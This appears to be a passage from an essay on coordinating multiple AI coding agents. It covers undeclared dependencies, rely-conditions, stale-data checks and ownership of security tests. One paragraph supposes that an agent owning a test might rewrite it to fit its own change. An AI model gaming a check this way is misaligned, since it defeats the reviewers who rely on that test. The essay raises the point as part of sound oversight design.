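*AECP* (2026) applies a similar rule to interfaces. When an interface changes, every agent registered as depending on it must look at the new version before finishing. This would help with a renamed function, but the login rule does not appear in any function's name, inputs or outputs.

### Assumptions that nobody declares

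B's agent may never have opened the central login code. It copied the structure of the other pages, and its page worked. To declare the dependency, it would have had to notice that its page was safe without login code only because the central code handled login.

Software can infer some dependencies, but this one is hard to infer. *VERDICT* (2026), a system for proving programs correct, has each agent record its assumptions about the functions its code calls, then reconciles those assumptions with what the functions' own agents publish. B's page never calls the login check, so this method has no call to work from. *S-Bus* (2026) tracks what an agent reads, which doesn't help if the agent never read the relevant file.

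A's assumption is easier to detect. A must have searched for all the pages to edit them. A record of the 40 files it found would not include the invoice page, which did not exist in its copy. Database researchers call an item that appears later like this a phantom, and handle it by guarding the search condition as well as the items found. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes the same for agents. If the system had recorded that A searched for every file in the pages folder, B's new file would match the search and trigger a fresh check, even if B had declared nothing.

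Jones's defaults treat a program with no rely-condition as assuming that nothing will change, and a program with no guarantee-condition as free to change anything. Applied to code changes, these defaults require a new review for nearly every pair with a missing declaration, which is safe but brings back most of the review work. The opposite default, that an undeclared assumption doesn't exist, lets the invoice page through without a new review.

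Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this trade-off for agents that operate live systems. They used 16 operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting somebody a role, and changed the data between the moment the agent read it and the moment it acted. They then compared three checks on the action:

| Check before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Undeclared hazards missed, out of 5 |
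|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 2 |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 2 |
| Do the declared conditions still hold? | 0% | 5 |

All three stopped every unsafe action that the declared conditions covered. The first two missed hazards in tables that they didn't track. The percentages are not rates to expect in practice, because they depend on the mix of changes in the test and the researchers chose the five hazards because they lay outside the declarations. But the results do show that reacting to any change interrupts a lot of safe work, while reacting only to declared conditions misses whatever nobody thought to declare.

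Declared conditions also let the system tell an agent exactly what went wrong. The agents retried the unsafe action after 48% of blocks when they were told only that a version had changed and were given possibly outdated data, but after 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

Some conditions are hard even for specialists to write. *The Complexity of Interference* (Yatapanage, 2026) discusses a program that frees unused memory while another program is still moving pointers. Freeing memory is safe only if the other program marks an object after pointing to it and before deleting any other pointer. A rely-condition compares the data before and after a block of steps, so it can't directly express what must happen in between. Code changes can also depend on order, as with the renamed database column described earlier.

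### Who looks after rules for the whole system

A project can also check the rule itself, regardless of what the agents declared. For the website, a test could get the full list of pages from the merged program, request each one without logging in, and fail if any returns something other than the login form. This test passes on A's change alone and on B's alone, but fails on the merge. Unlike A's own tests, it covers pages that A never saw, because its list comes from the running program. It would still miss a page that another program serves.

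The test has to run on the exact version that is about to become the main branch. Zheng and colleagues show why with an agent that deletes a file only if nothing refers to it. A simple check found references that already existed, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was adding at that moment, and the file was deleted. Making the two programs take turns prevented every such error. A merge queue prevents the same kind of error in code by making changes take turns, provided it runs the test.

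Bashi AI's test of row-level security, which controls which database rows each user can see, runs only after a merge. A clash that exposed one customer's data to another could therefore reach the main branch before the test failed. The company releases from a separate branch, so somebody could still stop the fault before it affected customers.

Whoever is responsible for the rule, such as the security team, should own such a test. If the agent working on logins owns it, that agent may rewrite the test to fit its own change, for instance by replacing the full list of pages with the 40 it knows about. The test also needs a list of exceptions, because a few pages, including the login form, must stay public. If the security team owns both the test and the list, the platform can require the team's approval for any edit to them. The team then reviews changes to the rule and requests for new public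 pages, but not every new page.

This answers much of the objection about the work involved, because a machine repeats the check and people step in only when it fails or someone wants to change the rule. The check also works whether the fault is accidental or deliberate, which matters because someone could split a harmful effect across several changes that each look harmless.

A person or an agent has to read the combined code to check any rule that no test covers. *Synthesis merging*, a lead developer's account of integrating other engineers' AI-assisted work, reports that three pull requests that had each passed CI produced 14 test failures when combined. Some of those failures may not have been clashes between the requests. One cause was a new size limit that rejected the short replies in existing tests, and that could have failed on its own branch. In another merge, Git reported no conflict,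 and the developer found a duplicated function call only by reading the result.

The lead developer had twelve pull requests from six engineers to integrate in one day. The easiest, a bug fix that overlapped with no other change, took 15 minutes. At that rate, twelve would take three hours and a hundred more than three working days. The two engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews had mattered when they compared a change with something outside its diff, the part of reviewing that requires knowledge of the rest of the system.
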